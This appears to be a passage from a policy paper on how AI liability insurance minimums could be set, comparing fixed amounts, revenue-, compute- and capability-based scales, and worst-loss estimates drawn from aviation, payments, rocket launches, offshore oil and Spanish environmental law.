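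Small trucking companies reply that very few crashes cost more than $750,000, and the regulator itself described catastrophic crashes as relatively rare. They argue that a higher minimum would raise premiums for every owner with one or two trucks to pay for a few cases. Large companies would hardly notice, because they usually carry more cover already and can bear some of their own losses. Many customers also require any trucker they hire to have $1 million of cover, which suggests that raising the minimum to that level would cost little but not achieve much.

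If large losses are so rare, the extra cover should be cheap. Suppose that one truck in 2,000 causes a $2 million loss each year, and that no other crash costs more than $750,000. Raising the minimum from $750,000 to $2 million would add $1.25 million to the insurer's payment for that crash, or $625 a year for each of the 2,000 trucks. The premium would rise by more than this, because insurers also charge for their expenses and for the risk that their estimate is wrong. Truckers also fear that a higher limit might lead to larger settlements for the same injuries, because claimants' lawyers often negotiate with the policy limit in view.

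How much these points matter depends on the size of victims' losses, and the old minimum makes those losses harder to measure. Under a policy with a $750,000 limit, the insurer records a payment of $750,000 whether the victims lost $800,000 or $8 million. If the trucking company has no other insurance or assets, the victims have little reason to prove their full loss in court. Insurance records will therefore show few payments above the minimum even if many losses exceed it. The truckers are probably right that most crashes cause losses well below $750,000, but this is weak evidence about how large the other losses are. To set a better minimum, a regulator needs data on victims' losses as well as on insurers' payments.

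### What carries over to AI

Some of these lessons apply to any fixed sum. An AI law that sets a minimum can index it to prices in a single sentence, and there is little reason not to. It can also require companies and insurers to report losses above the policy limit, so that whoever reviews the minimum has the data that was missing for trucking.

Setting the first amount is much harder for AI than for motor vehicles. The loss from a vehicle accident depends on easily observed things such as the vehicle's weight, its speed and the number of people nearby. Insurers have also paid motor claims for more than a century, so legislators can use that record to pick an amount that covers nearly every accident. Self-driving cars can fail in new ways, but the injuries they cause are familiar, so Germany could start from its ordinary caps and double them.

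A general-purpose AI model has no comparable starting point. One customer may use it to write advertisements and another to control industrial equipment, so the same fault can be harmless for one and enormously damaging for the other. A fault can also harm many customers on the same day. Claims data will arrive faster than it did for Germany's self-driving vehicles, because more than a billion people already use AI. But most of it will concern small, frequent losses and will reveal little about the rare disasters for which a high minimum would matter most.

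The amount can also go out of date for reasons unrelated to prices. Suppose a law requires $10 million of cover from a company whose model has one million users, which is $10 per user. Two years later, the model has 100 million users and can make payments on their behalf. With inflation at 3 percent a year, indexation has raised the required cover to $10.6 million, or about 11 cents per user.

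## Amounts that grow with revenue, computing power or capability

The same required amount of cover can be a heavy burden for one company and trivial for another. Suppose a law requires $50 million of cover and insurers charge 2 percent, or $1 million a year. A start-up with revenue of $5 million would spend a fifth of it on the premium. A company with revenue of $300 billion takes in $1 million in less than two minutes. If that company is worth over a trillion dollars, the insurance adds almost nothing to what its victims could already collect. Lowering the requirement to $1 million would help the start-up but also cut the protection for victims of every mid-sized company.

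The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a state policy report, notes that liability "scales automatically with the risk". A company that does ten times as much harm owes ten times as much, without anyone choosing a number. Required cover, however, grows only if the law ties it to something a regulator can measure.

### What each scale measures

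Revenue roughly tracks the total cost of ordinary accidents, because a company that does more business can harm more people. Revenue also indicates what the company can afford, and auditors already check it.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a company uses to train a model. The US frontier laws set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Models trained with more compute can usually do more, so legislators use compute as a rough proxy for capability. A developer knows the figure as soon as training ends, before anyone has tested the model.

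A capability tier groups models by their results in tests of dangerous abilities, such as whether a model gives a novice useful help in making a biological weapon. These tests measure danger more directly than revenue or computing power does, but their results are harder to interpret.

The scale used to set the required amount should mainly reflect the size of a possible loss, because an accident that does $1 billion of damage takes $1 billion to compensate, however unlikely it was. An insurer's premium, by contrast, depends on both the size of the loss and its probability.

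### Aircraft cover by weight

Aviation law uses a scale of this kind. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 785/2004* (2004) requires airlines and other operators to insure each aircraft against the harm an accident does to third parties, meaning anyone except passengers and on-duty crew. The minimum amount rises with the aircraft's certified maximum take-off mass across ten bands, from 0.75 million Special Drawing Rights (SDRs) for aircraft under 500 kg to 700 million for those of 500,000 kg or more. The SDR, the International Monetary Fund's unit of account, was worth €1.04 in March 2008, according to the European Commission (2008).

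An airliner with a maximum take-off mass of 79,000 kg needs 300 million SDRs of third-party cover, the amount set for the band from 50,000 to 200,000 kg. If it carries 180 passengers, it also needs 250,000 SDRs for each of them, which adds 45 million. The total is 345 million SDRs, plus much smaller amounts for baggage and cargo. A private plane of 1,100 kg needs 3 million SDRs of third-party cover, a hundredth of the airliner's amount.

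Weight suits this purpose because heavier aircraft can do more damage, which is the European Commission's reason for the bands, and because the figure on an aircraft's certificate is beyond dispute. Weight doesn't reflect how well an airline maintains its planes, so a careless airline needs the same amount of cover as a careful one with the same aircraft. Insurers address that difference through the terms of the cover, which Weil notes they have long made conditional on airworthiness and pilots' qualifications.

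The regulation sets a minimum amount of insurance but doesn't cap what the airline owes. The weakness of its scale is that the steps are too large. An aircraft certified at 11,999 kg needs 18 million SDRs of third-party cover, while one certified at 12,000 kg needs 80 million.

### A formula for payment firms

AI has no equivalent of take-off mass, so a regulator may have to combine several imperfect measures. European regulators did this for two new types of financial firm. Payment initiation services connect an online shop to the customer's bank so the customer can pay by transfer. Account information services show a customer's accounts at several banks in one place. Firms that offer only these services don't hold customers' money, and EU lawmakers thought it disproportionate to make them hold capital against losses, so they must have insurance or a comparable guarantee instead.

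The European Banking Authority's *Guidelines on Professional Indemnity Insurance under PSD2* (2017) provide a formula for the amount:

required cover = amount for risk profile + amount for type of activity + amount for size of activity

For a payment initiation firm, the risk profile starts with the refunds that customers and banks requested in the past year for losses the firm is liable for, which add to the required cover euro for euro. The number of payments adds a further amount. The type of activity adds €50,000 if the firm also runs a business outside payments, unless it can show that this business does not affect its payment services. The size of activity depends on the total value of the payments.

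For the number and value of payments, the formula applies a lower rate to each successive band. The firm needs cover equal to 40 percent of the first €500,000 of payments, 25 percent of the next €500,000, 10 percent of the next €4 million, 5 percent of the next €5 million and 0.025 percent of everything above €10 million.

A hypothetical firm handled 400,000 payments worth €20 million last year, received €30,000 of refund requests and has no other business. For the number of payments, the formula adds 40 percent of the first 10,000, 25 percent of the next 90,000 and 10 percent of the remaining 300,000, and treats the result, 56,500, as euros. The value of the payments adds €977,500 and the refund requests add €30,000, so the required cover is €1,064,000. The table compares this firm with others ten and a hundred times as large.

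| Payments in the year | Refund requests | Amount for number | Amount for value | Required cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000, worth €20 million | €30,000 | €56,500 | €977,500 | €1.06 million |
| 4 million, worth €200 million | €300,000 | €266,500 | €1,022,500 | €1.59 million |
| 40 million, worth €2 billion | €3 million | €574,000 | €1,472,500 | €5.05 million |

The largest firm does a hundred times as much business as the smallest but, by design, needs less than five times as much cover. The draft formula had a top rate of 2.5 percent, which would have required about €55 million of cover from the largest firm. Some firms objected that they might not find insurance at a reasonable price. The European Banking Authority's *Final Report on Guidelines on Professional Indemnity Insurance under PSD2* (2017) accepts the concern about very large firms and cuts the top rate to 0.025 percent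 so that the amount would "taper off".

The cut leaves large firms' customers less well protected, even though the scale rises with size. If a software fault sent 1 percent of a year's payments to the wrong accounts, the smallest firm in the table would owe €200,000 and have €1 million in cover, while the largest would owe €20 million and have only €5 million in cover.

There is also little evidence to support the rates. The slices resemble those in an older EU rule on payment firms' capital. The European Banking Authority acknowledged that data on claims and insurance costs were limited because the services were new.

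Some of the details would be useful in an AI law whatever the rates. Firms must recalculate the amount at least once a year. A new firm uses its own forecasts, with a floor of €50,000 for each of three measures, so a payment initiation firm starts with at least €150,000 of cover even if it forecasts almost no business. Regulators should also check that the policy has no retention that could hinder refunds.

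### The thresholds in AI law

AI laws already sort companies by compute and revenue, though for other purposes. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A developer counts as "large", and has extra duties, if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

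New York first defined large developers by compute, then adopted California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois uses the same two figures, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains.

A discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act also set the threshold for large developers at $500 million of revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The commentary *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* observed that the draft had a lower tier starting at $50 million, but that nearly every lab was either "large" or not covered at all. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) itself counts spending on AI development as well as revenue and adds a tier for "very large" developers. It was still in committee in September, according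 to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

The EU's AI Act has a lower compute threshold. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which bring it under the rules for systemic risk. The European Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, including its benchmark results and number of business users.

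| Law or bill | Training compute | Further test for the higher tiers |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | more than 10²⁶ operations | revenue above $500 million in a year |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" | more than 10²⁶ operations | over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending |
| FRONTIER Act, "very large" | more than 10²⁶ operations | over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending |
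| EU AI Act | more than 10²⁵ operations | none |

Each company defines its own capability levels. California and New York require large developers to define the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and both allow several tiers. Two companies can therefore set different thresholds for the same ability. A law that used these levels to set amounts would first need a common definition.

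So far none of these thresholds determines an amount of cover. Weil would let the minimum vary "in different circumstances" but does not specify which. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the state charges large developers a share of what it spends on running the law, but none of that money goes to victims.

### Two companies under three rules

Suppose a software company has revenue of $20 billion a year and a modest model that sorts email and drafts replies. A biology start-up has revenue of $50 million and a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. The software company trained its model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and the start-up used 5 × 10²⁵.

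The table applies three invented rules. The capability rule requires $20 million of cover for a model without dangerous abilities and $1 billion for one that could give serious help with a biological weapon.

| Rule | Software company | Biology start-up |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent of yearly revenue | $1 billion | $2.5 million |
| $1 million for every 10²⁴ training operations | $20 million | $50 million |
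| Capability tier | $20 million | $1 billion |

The revenue rule requires 400 times as much cover from the software company as from the start-up. The capability rule requires 50 times as much from the start-up as from the software company, and the compute rule requires 2.5 times as much from the start-up. The statutory thresholds don't distinguish between the two companies, because both models are above the European threshold and below the American one of 10²⁶ operations. Neither company is therefore a frontier developer in the US, so the software company's $20 billion in revenue doesn't matter there.

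If the start-up's model contributed to an attack and a court held the company liable for $600 million, the revenue rule would guarantee the victims $2.5 million. They would have to seek the rest from a company that probably could not pay it. The software company could probably pay most claims without insurance. Scaling by revenue alone therefore requires the most cover from the companies for which the judgment-proof problem is smallest.

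The capability rule also has a problem, because the start-up probably couldn't buy $1 billion of insurance. CSIS puts the highest limits on specialist AI policies at $25 million to $50 million per company. Even if an insurer offered the full amount at 2 percent, the premium would be $20 million a year, or 40 percent of the start-up's revenue. Weil thinks the system is working when a company has to change direction because it can't afford the premium for its practices. That is persuasive if the price reflects the danger. But if insurers refuse because they have no data, the requirement bans the start-up's model even though nobody decided it should be banned.

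Revenue is still useful because it is a reasonable guide to many small losses that add up, while capability is a better guide to a single very large loss. If the software company has 100 million customers and a fault costs each of them $5, the total is $500 million, even though the model has no dangerous abilities. The start-up has too few customers for small losses to add up to that much.

### Revenue comes late

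A company can create danger long before it earns anything. A lab that has trained a powerful model but not released it has no sales from it, so a requirement of 5 percent of revenue may amount to nothing. Yet thieves could steal the model, or it could cause harm while the lab's own staff use it. California's law requires large developers to report on the danger of internal use. A company that gives its model away can also have many users and little revenue.

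Labs spend heavily before they sell, so it helps to count development spending as well as revenue. But the FRONTIER Act treats a company as "large" only if it passes both the revenue and spending tests, so a lab that has spent $5 billion and earned $10 million over three years would not qualify. An insurance rule could avoid this gap by calculating one amount from revenue and another from spending, and requiring the higher of the two.

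Fast growth causes a similar delay. Suppose a company's revenue rises from $400 million to $4 billion in a year. Under a 5 percent rule that uses the previous year's revenue, it needs $20 million of cover, although 5 percent of its current revenue is $200 million. Workers' compensation insurers adjust for such changes at the end of the year by comparing an employer's estimated payroll with its actual payroll, as Weil describes. That corrects the premium, but nobody can increase the cover for an accident that has already happened. The required amount therefore has to be based on a forecast, or the company has to update it during the year. The FRONTIER Act checks revenue and spending on the first day of each month, which would be frequent enough.

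Revenue can also overstate the danger. Both California's law and the FRONTIER Act include affiliates' revenue, so a company can't lower its total by moving its AI work into a subsidiary with no sales. If required cover were based on that total, a retail group with a small AI lab would need more cover because of its shops' revenue. Counting only AI revenue would be fairer, but the company would have to decide how much of each sale to attribute to AI.

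### Cheaper training

As chips become cheaper and companies spend more on them, more models pass a fixed compute threshold. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that a handful of models exceeded 10²⁶ operations when Illinois passed its law, but that analysts expected about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Many of these models will no longer be among the most capable, so requiring the same large amount of cover for each would burden companies well behind the frontier.

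Better training methods have the opposite effect, because they let a company reach the same ability with less compute. If they halve the compute needed each year, a model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would take 2.5 × 10²⁵ in 2029. It would be just as dangerous but well under the threshold. California's legislature anticipated something like this when it found that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risks in future.

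The FRONTIER Act lets the responsible official raise its thresholds but not lower them, as Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) confirms. The official must review the thresholds at least every two years and consider advances in both hardware and algorithms. Raising a threshold helps when cheaper chips bring harmless models above it, but if more efficient training brings dangerous models below it, lowering it would require a new law. California requires a state department to review its definitions and make recommendations, and does not restrict the review to increases, according to the text on Counsel Stack.

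Measuring compute in dollars does not solve the problem either. SB 3444, the Illinois bill that OpenAI supports, covers models that took more than $100 million of compute to train, according to Tech Newsday. If the price of computing halves, training a model has to take twice as many operations to reach the threshold.

The main argument for using compute is that it is hard to dispute and known early, which makes it more useful for deciding which models need testing than for setting the amount of cover. The EU's presumption uses compute in roughly this way. A model that used enough compute comes under the rules, and the Commission can add one that used less if it turns out to be as capable.

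### Who decides the tier

When a capability tier determines the amount of cover, a company can save a lot of money if its model scores low on a test. Under the invented rule, the start-up would need $980 million less cover if its model scored just below the line. At a 2 percent premium, that would save it $19.6 million a year. A company that designs its own tests could choose ones that are unlikely to show the model's full ability, or stop before testers find the most effective way to draw it out.

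Outside testers reduce this problem but do not remove it if the developer selects and pays them. Weil criticizes private auditors in general for this, comparing them to the credit-rating agencies that, before 2008, graded securities for the banks issuing them. Weil would rather have insurers assess the danger, because they lose money if they underestimate it.

This works for the premium but is harder to apply to the required amount. Weil argues that the government could set minimum amounts without judging which models are safe. But if the minimum depends on capability, someone has to assign each model to a tier. An insurer might not be neutral, since it could prefer a lower tier to make its client easier to insure, or a higher one to sell a larger policy.

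A government body could make the decision itself, but companies would need to know the criteria in advance, and the EU shows how difficult that is. Kierans and colleagues find that, apart from the number of business users and the size of the model, it is unclear what would lead the Commission to treat a model as having high-impact capabilities. That vagueness may be tolerable when the decision triggers a duty to document risks, but companies would probably go to court over one that required them to carry $1 billion of insurance.

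Reversing the burden of proof would make the tests harder to exploit. Every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute would start in the highest tier, and the developer could move it down by showing an independent tester that it lacks the dangerous ability. Developers could then no longer save money by running weak or incomplete tests, because their models would stay in the highest tier. But it is hard to prove that a model lacks an ability, so some harmless models would stay there too, and their developers would pay for cover they did not need.

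The yearly recalculation used for payment firms would be too slow for an AI company that releases several models a year. Weil lists events that should make an insurer reassess a policy, including a new frontier training run, the release of a model's weights and the discovery of abilities beyond those already evaluated. A law could require a new decision on the company's tier after the same events.

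### Steps and slices

If required cover rises in steps, companies have a reason to stay just below each step. Today's AI thresholds determine who has to publish documents and undergo audits, so the benefit of staying below them is limited. It would be much larger if crossing $500 million in revenue raised the required cover from $10 million to $500 million. A company with revenue of $499 million might then delay a product launch. If there were a similar step at 10²⁶ operations, a company planning a training run of 1.1 × 10²⁶ might stop at 9.9 × 10²⁵.

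Setting cover in slices solves most of this problem for revenue and compute. If a company needs cover equal to 5 percent of its revenue up to $1 billion and 0.5 percent of any revenue above that, one more dollar of revenue never adds more than five cents of cover. Legislators can keep the existing thresholds to decide who has to insure and use slices to decide how much cover they need.

Required cover is harder to raise gradually when it depends on test results, because these usually place a model either above or below a threshold. But the resulting jump in cover may be desirable, because a company can avoid it by making its model less dangerous, for example by removing the model's knowledge of dangerous pathogens. Holding back sales to stay below a revenue threshold has no such safety benefit. The jump does harm only if the company changes the test result without changing the model, which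 is another reason to have independent testers.

A regulator could add the scales together, as the payment formula does. Suppose the law adds the invented capability amount to the amounts for the two slices of revenue. The software company would need $20 million for its model, $50 million for its first $1 billion of revenue and $95 million for the other $19 billion, or $165 million in total. The biology start-up would need $1 billion for its model and $2.5 million for its revenue. Each company's amount would then reflect the type of loss that company is most likely to cause.

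The $1 billion is still a guess. A test can show that one model is more dangerous than another, but not how much damage in dollars the model could do, so someone has to estimate that.

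## Amounts based on an estimate of the worst loss

A law can order an estimate of the worst loss each company or system could cause and require that much cover, rather than setting a guessed amount for each capability tier.

The case for basing cover on the worst loss is that cover should match the harm a company could cause. Insurance beyond the largest possible loss costs money without protecting anyone, but if a company carries far less than that, victims depend on its own assets for the rest. Revenue and computing power are only indirect guides to that loss.

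A falling rocket could in principle hit a full stadium, and almost any activity has some possible outcome that bad. Regulators can therefore limit the estimate by excluding outcomes below a stated probability. The largest remaining loss is the maximum probable loss.

### Rating a rocket launch

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial rocket launches in the United States and sets how much cover each company needs. Its rules, in eCFR's *Part 440—Financial Responsibility*, treat a loss to the public as probable if it has at least a 1 in 10 million chance. For government property and staff involved in the launch, the cut-off is 1 in 100,000.

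The company first sends the FAA its flight plan and a description of the rocket. The FAA then simulates thousands of accidents, covering every foreseeable failure at every stage of the flight, as it explained in a report to Congress (FAA, 2021). For each accident, it calculates the probability, where the debris would land, and how many people the debris would kill or seriously injure. It combines these results to find the chance of at least one casualty, at least two, and so on. It then multiplies the number of casualties at the 1 in 10 million cut-off by $3 million. A similar calculation covers damage to buildings.

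The table shows invented results for one launch, leaving out property damage.

| Casualties | Chance of at least this many | Loss at $3 million each | Loss at $6 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1 million | $30 million | $60 million |
| 30 | 1 in 10 million | $90 million | $180 million |
| 170 | 1 in 1 billion | $510 million | $1.02 billion |

The FAA would require $90 million of cover for this launch. Actual requirements are often around $100 million, according to *Part 440 Financial Responsibility* (2024) by the FAA Aerospace Rulemaking Committee, a mostly industry group that advised the agency.

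The FAA can't require more than $500 million for claims by the public or $100 million for government property, whatever the simulations show. If insurers worldwide offer less than that at a reasonable cost, the lower amount applies. Under the rules, the federal government also pays claims above the required cover, up to $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars, if Congress approves the money. According to the FAA's report, this provision would expire in September 2025 unless Congress extended it.

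The launch rules avoid several gaps that can make a required amount misleading. The policy limit applies separately to each accident. The insurer must pay from the first dollar, unless the company has set aside money to pay the retention. It must also pay even if the company has gone bankrupt or stopped paying its premiums.

### Two errors in opposite directions

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has criticised the FAA's figures for years. In 2012 GAO warned that a wrong estimate would either make launch companies buy too much insurance or leave the government with too much of the risk.

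The FAA's older method estimated how many people would be under the debris if the rocket broke up, rather than simulating individual accidents. It increased that number by half near the launch site to allow for fires and collapsing buildings. It then valued each casualty at $3 million and added half of the total for property damage. According to GAO's *Commercial Space Launch Insurance* (2017), FAA contractors found that this method probably overestimated the number of casualties and undervalued each one, two errors that partly offset each other.

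The FAA then corrected only one of the two errors. It introduced the simulations and reduced its allowance for property damage, which both tended to lower the required cover, but it kept the value of $3 million per casualty. Correcting only one of two opposite errors can make the final amount less accurate. GAO asked the FAA to update the $3 million, and in January 2025 the FAA was still deciding whether to.

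The $3 million figure dates from 1988, when juries often awarded about $1 million for a death in a transport accident and the FAA wanted a margin of safety. A later study for the agency suggested roughly doubling the figure. If it had risen with US consumer prices, it would have been about $8.2 million in 2025.

The advisory committee wanted to keep the $3 million figure. It pointed out that about 1,000 US launches since 1986 had not injured any uninvolved members of the public. But that record reflects how often accidents hurt people, not how much compensation an injured person would need. The committee itself cited an average of $5.2 million for a death in a small-aircraft accident.

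In 1996 the FAA considered setting the cut-off at 1 in 1 million, but expected that no loss to the public would be that likely, so the required cover would be zero. It did not think Congress had intended that, so it chose 1 in 10 million to get a measurable amount. The FAA Aerospace Rulemaking Committee objected that this cut-off has no basis in actuarial science, and recommended 1 in 1 million. In the invented example, that would reduce the required cover from $90 million to $30 million.

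The committee is right about where the number came from, but 1 in 1 million would also be a policy choice, because the cut-off decides which rare losses the company must insure and which the government or the victims must bear. The safety record provides far too little evidence to choose between chances of 1 in 1 million and 1 in 10 million. Even if one launch in 1,000 hurt a bystander, a run of 1,000 launches without a casualty would happen more than a third of the time.

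### Barrels of oil

US rules for offshore oil use a simpler estimate that needs no probabilities. The operator calculates how much oil its facility could spill in the worst case. It then looks up the required cover in *Coverage Requirements For Worst Case Oil Spill Discharge Volumes*, from the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM), which oversees offshore energy in federal waters.

| Worst-case spill | Required cover in federal waters |
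|---|---|
| over 1,000 and up to 35,000 barrels | $35 million |
| over 35,000 and up to 70,000 barrels | $70 million |
| over 70,000 and up to 105,000 barrels | $105 million |
| over 105,000 barrels | $150 million |

Facilities outside federal waters have an extra tier of $10 million for spills of up to 10,000 barrels.

BOEM explains that the operator of a production platform adds up the capacity of its tanks and flow lines, the oil that could leak from a broken pipeline, and the flow from a blowout of its most productive well. To set the amount of cover, the operator must count four times the flow expected from the well in the first 24 hours, according to the legal website FindLaw. Suppose a platform has 5,000 barrels in tanks and lines, could lose 1,000 from a pipeline, and has a well that would release 10,000 barrels on the first day. Its worst case is 5,000 + 1,000 + 40,000 = 46,000 barrels,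 so the operator needs $70 million of cover.

The operator has a reason to underestimate the volume, since a lower figure can mean a smaller policy. Government geoscientists and engineers therefore check the operator's calculations and assumptions independently, according to BOEM's *Worst Case Discharge Determination*. The agency can also raise a dangerous facility's required amount by one or more tiers, up to a maximum of $150 million, according to FindLaw's *How much OSFR must I demonstrate?*

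The estimate can understate the worst loss because it is based on only four days' flow, whereas the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010 lasted 87 days. The required cover also stops rising for the largest potential spills. It is $1,000 per barrel at the top of each of the first three tiers, but only $150 per barrel for a facility that could spill a million barrels.

### Spain's ranking of accidents

Spain requires cover for the cost of repairing environmental damage. The operator of a risky site must estimate its own worst loss, but the rules determine which accident the amount is based on.

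The operator, or a consultant it hires, carries out a risk analysis that follows a published standard, according to Consorseguros' *Competencias administrativas y coordinación en la aplicación de la normativa*. The analysis lists possible accidents, estimates the probability of each and assigns a value to the environmental damage it would cause. The risk of each accident is its probability multiplied by its damage, according to the chamber of commerce Cámara de Zaragoza. The operator then adds up the risks, starting with the least damaging accident, until the sum reaches 95 percent of the total risk. The most damaging accident in that group determines the required cover.

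The figures below are for an invented chemical store. They are all in euros, although the official method ranks accidents by a damage index and puts a monetary value only on the chosen one.

| Accident | Chance per year | Damage | Risk (chance × damage) | Running share of total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small leak | 1 in 10 | €200,000 | €20,000 | 39% |
| Burst tank | 1 in 100 | €2 million | €20,000 | 78% |
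| Fire that pollutes a river | 1 in 1,000 | €9 million | €9,000 | 96% |
| Explosion that pollutes a wetland | 1 in 50,000 | €100 million | €2,000 | 100% |

The fire brings the running total above 95 percent, so the store needs €9 million of cover, plus an allowance for emergency measures. The explosion doesn't raise this amount, even though it would do 11 times as much damage.

An advantage of this rule is that nobody has to choose a probability cut-off for each industry. But it can lower the required cover for a company that is careless about small accidents. Suppose the store lets its small leaks become ten times as frequent, so that one happens every year. Their risk rises to €200,000, and the leaks and the burst tank together now make up just over 95 percent of the total risk. The required cover falls from €9 million to €2 million, although the fire is as likely and as damaging as before.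 The same could happen to an AI company whose model makes thousands of small billing errors a year, because those errors could push a rare disaster into the 5 percent of risk that the rule leaves out.

An operator whose worst loss is estimated at between €300,000 and €2 million needs no cover if it has a recognised environmental management certificate, according to Consejería de Desarrollo Sostenible de Castilla-La Mancha (2020), a regional environment department. It still has to calculate that loss and declare why it is exempt.

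The required cover can't exceed €20 million, but the operator's liability has no limit, according to the guide from the environment ministry, MITECO. The amount also excludes harm to people and their property, which falls under other laws. That makes the estimate easier, since the operator has to work out only the cost of restoring soil, water, habitats and wildlife.

### What AI laws count as a catastrophe

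A legislator who wants an equivalent estimate for AI might start with the $1 billion thresholds already in AI laws and bills. California's frontier law defines a catastrophic risk partly by whether a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Anthropic's draft federal bill sets its $1 billion threshold alongside one of 50 deaths, and Illinois's SB 3444 sets its own alongside one of 100 deaths or serious injuries.

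These figures trigger legal duties or, in SB 3444, protection from lawsuits. They are not estimates of loss, and a $1 billion threshold does not show whether a disaster would cost $1 billion or $1 trillion.

The casualty and property parts of the threshold describe losses of different sizes. At the FAA's figure of $3 million per casualty, 50 casualties come to $150 million, less than a sixth of the $1 billion property threshold. A law that required $1 billion of cover because that figure appears in the definition of catastrophe would be based on a number that nobody chose for setting cover.

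### Published estimates

Weil's comparison with COVID-19 uses a US cost of $16 trillion, which matches the total in Cutler and Summers' *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus* (2020). Cutler and Summers projected about $7.6 trillion of lost output and added about $8.5 trillion for early deaths, lasting illness and worse mental health. They valued each life lost at $7 million.

The comparison is reasonable for a disaster such as an engineered epidemic, but a company would probably owe less than the full cost to society. US courts generally don't compensate a business for lost sales unless it has suffered injury or property damage of its own, so much of the lost output would probably never become a valid claim. Even if courts awarded only a tenth of the total, that $1.6 trillion would be 80 times the roughly $20 billion that Trout gives as the most commercial insurance could cover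 for one company.

Estimates for cyberattacks are also very large. In 2023 the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies modelled an attack on a major payments system. They estimated that it would reduce world output by $3.5 trillion over five years, a weighted average across three levels of severity. The scenario does not depend on AI, though AI might make such an attack easier.

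Actual losses have been much smaller. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers. Parametrix, which insures against cloud failures, estimated that the crash cost the largest US companies $5.4 billion. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that measures the cost of cyber incidents, estimated that the 2025 cyberattack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost £1.9 billion. Neither incident is known to have involved AI, but both show how one failure can spread to many businesses.

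The research organisation SaferAI came closer to the FAA's method in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). It built nine models of cyberattacks and divided each attack into steps. Human experts and language models estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, their chance of success and the harm they cause. SaferAI combined these estimates by running many simulations. The results are estimates of how much AI adds to the risk, which is useful to an insurer, but they don't give the largest loss a developer should insure.

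Nobody appears to have published a maximum probable loss for a frontier AI developer, and one would be hard to defend because errors in its inputs multiply. Suppose a faulty model stops a million businesses from working for five days, and each loses $2,000 a day. The total is $10 billion. If each of the three numbers could be half or twice as large, the total could be between $1.25 billion and $80 billion.

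### How much depends on the rarest losses

Probabilities add a further problem. Deaths from wars and epidemics follow a pattern in which a few events account for most of the total, and losses from AI might do the same. Suppose every serious AI incident costs at least $100 million, and larger losses become rarer according to this formula:

chance that a loss exceeds x = (x / $100 million)^(−a)

The number a measures how quickly large losses become rare. A loss twice as large is half as likely if a is 1, and about 35 percent as likely if a is 1.5. Setting the chance to 1/100 and solving for x gives the loss that only one incident in 100 exceeds, which is $100 million × 100^(1/a).

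| Percentile | Share of incidents that cost more | Loss if a = 1.5 | Loss if a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90th | 1 in 10 | $460 million | $1 billion |
| 99th | 1 in 100 | $2.2 billion | $10 billion |
| 99.9th | 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | $100 billion |

A law that required cover up to the 99th percentile would thus require $2.2 billion if a = 1.5 or $10 billion if a = 1. At the 99.9th percentile, the two amounts differ by a factor of ten, and the gap keeps growing as the cut-off becomes stricter. If a developer had a 1 in 100 chance of a serious incident each year, the FAA's 1 in 10 million cut-off would require about $215 billion with a = 1.5 and $10 trillion with a = 1.

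The value of a could in principle be estimated from past incidents, but it would take about a hundred of them, each costing more than $100 million, to distinguish 1 from 1.5 with reasonable confidence. With only 20, the estimate could easily be wrong by 0.5 in either direction. AI systems also change so quickly that the first incidents might be a poor guide by the time the hundredth happened.

The formula is too simple at the extreme, since no real loss can grow without limit. But the problem also arises with realistic losses, because the difference between $2.2 billion and $10 billion already matters to a company that has to buy the cover.

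Pricing a fixed amount of cover is easier than choosing the amount. Under a policy with a $10 billion limit, an insurer would pay an average of about $280 million per incident if a is 1.5 and $560 million if a is 1. The premium might therefore be wrong by a factor of two, whereas the required cover might be wrong by a factor of five or ten. So uncertainty about rare losses is a stronger objection to basing the required amount on an estimate than to insuring the risk at all.

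### Rating a danger before it has caused a loss

Critics can object that AI has no history of large losses on which to base an estimate, so any figure would reflect the opinions of whoever produced it.

Defenders can answer that regulators have set insurance requirements without waiting for a disaster. The FAA has set required amounts since the 1980s, although no launch it licensed has hurt a bystander. Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated the damage from a major reactor accident in 1957, before the first large US civilian nuclear power plant opened. Its estimates of property damage ranged from about $500,000 to $7 billion, depending on the assumptions, and Congress instead based the required insurance on how much insurers would sell.

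Zhu (2026) notes in *Insurance of Agentic AI* that public loss data on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) remain limited. Cyber insurers also relied on scenarios and catastrophe models before they had extensive claims data, and Zhu expects insurance for AI agents to develop in a similar way.

The reply works best when data is missing only for the last step of an accident. The FAA lacks data on third-party deaths from rocket accidents, but it can calculate most of what leads to them. Rockets have failed many times, so engineers know a good deal about how they break up. They can use physics to work out where the pieces would land, and a census shows how many people live there.

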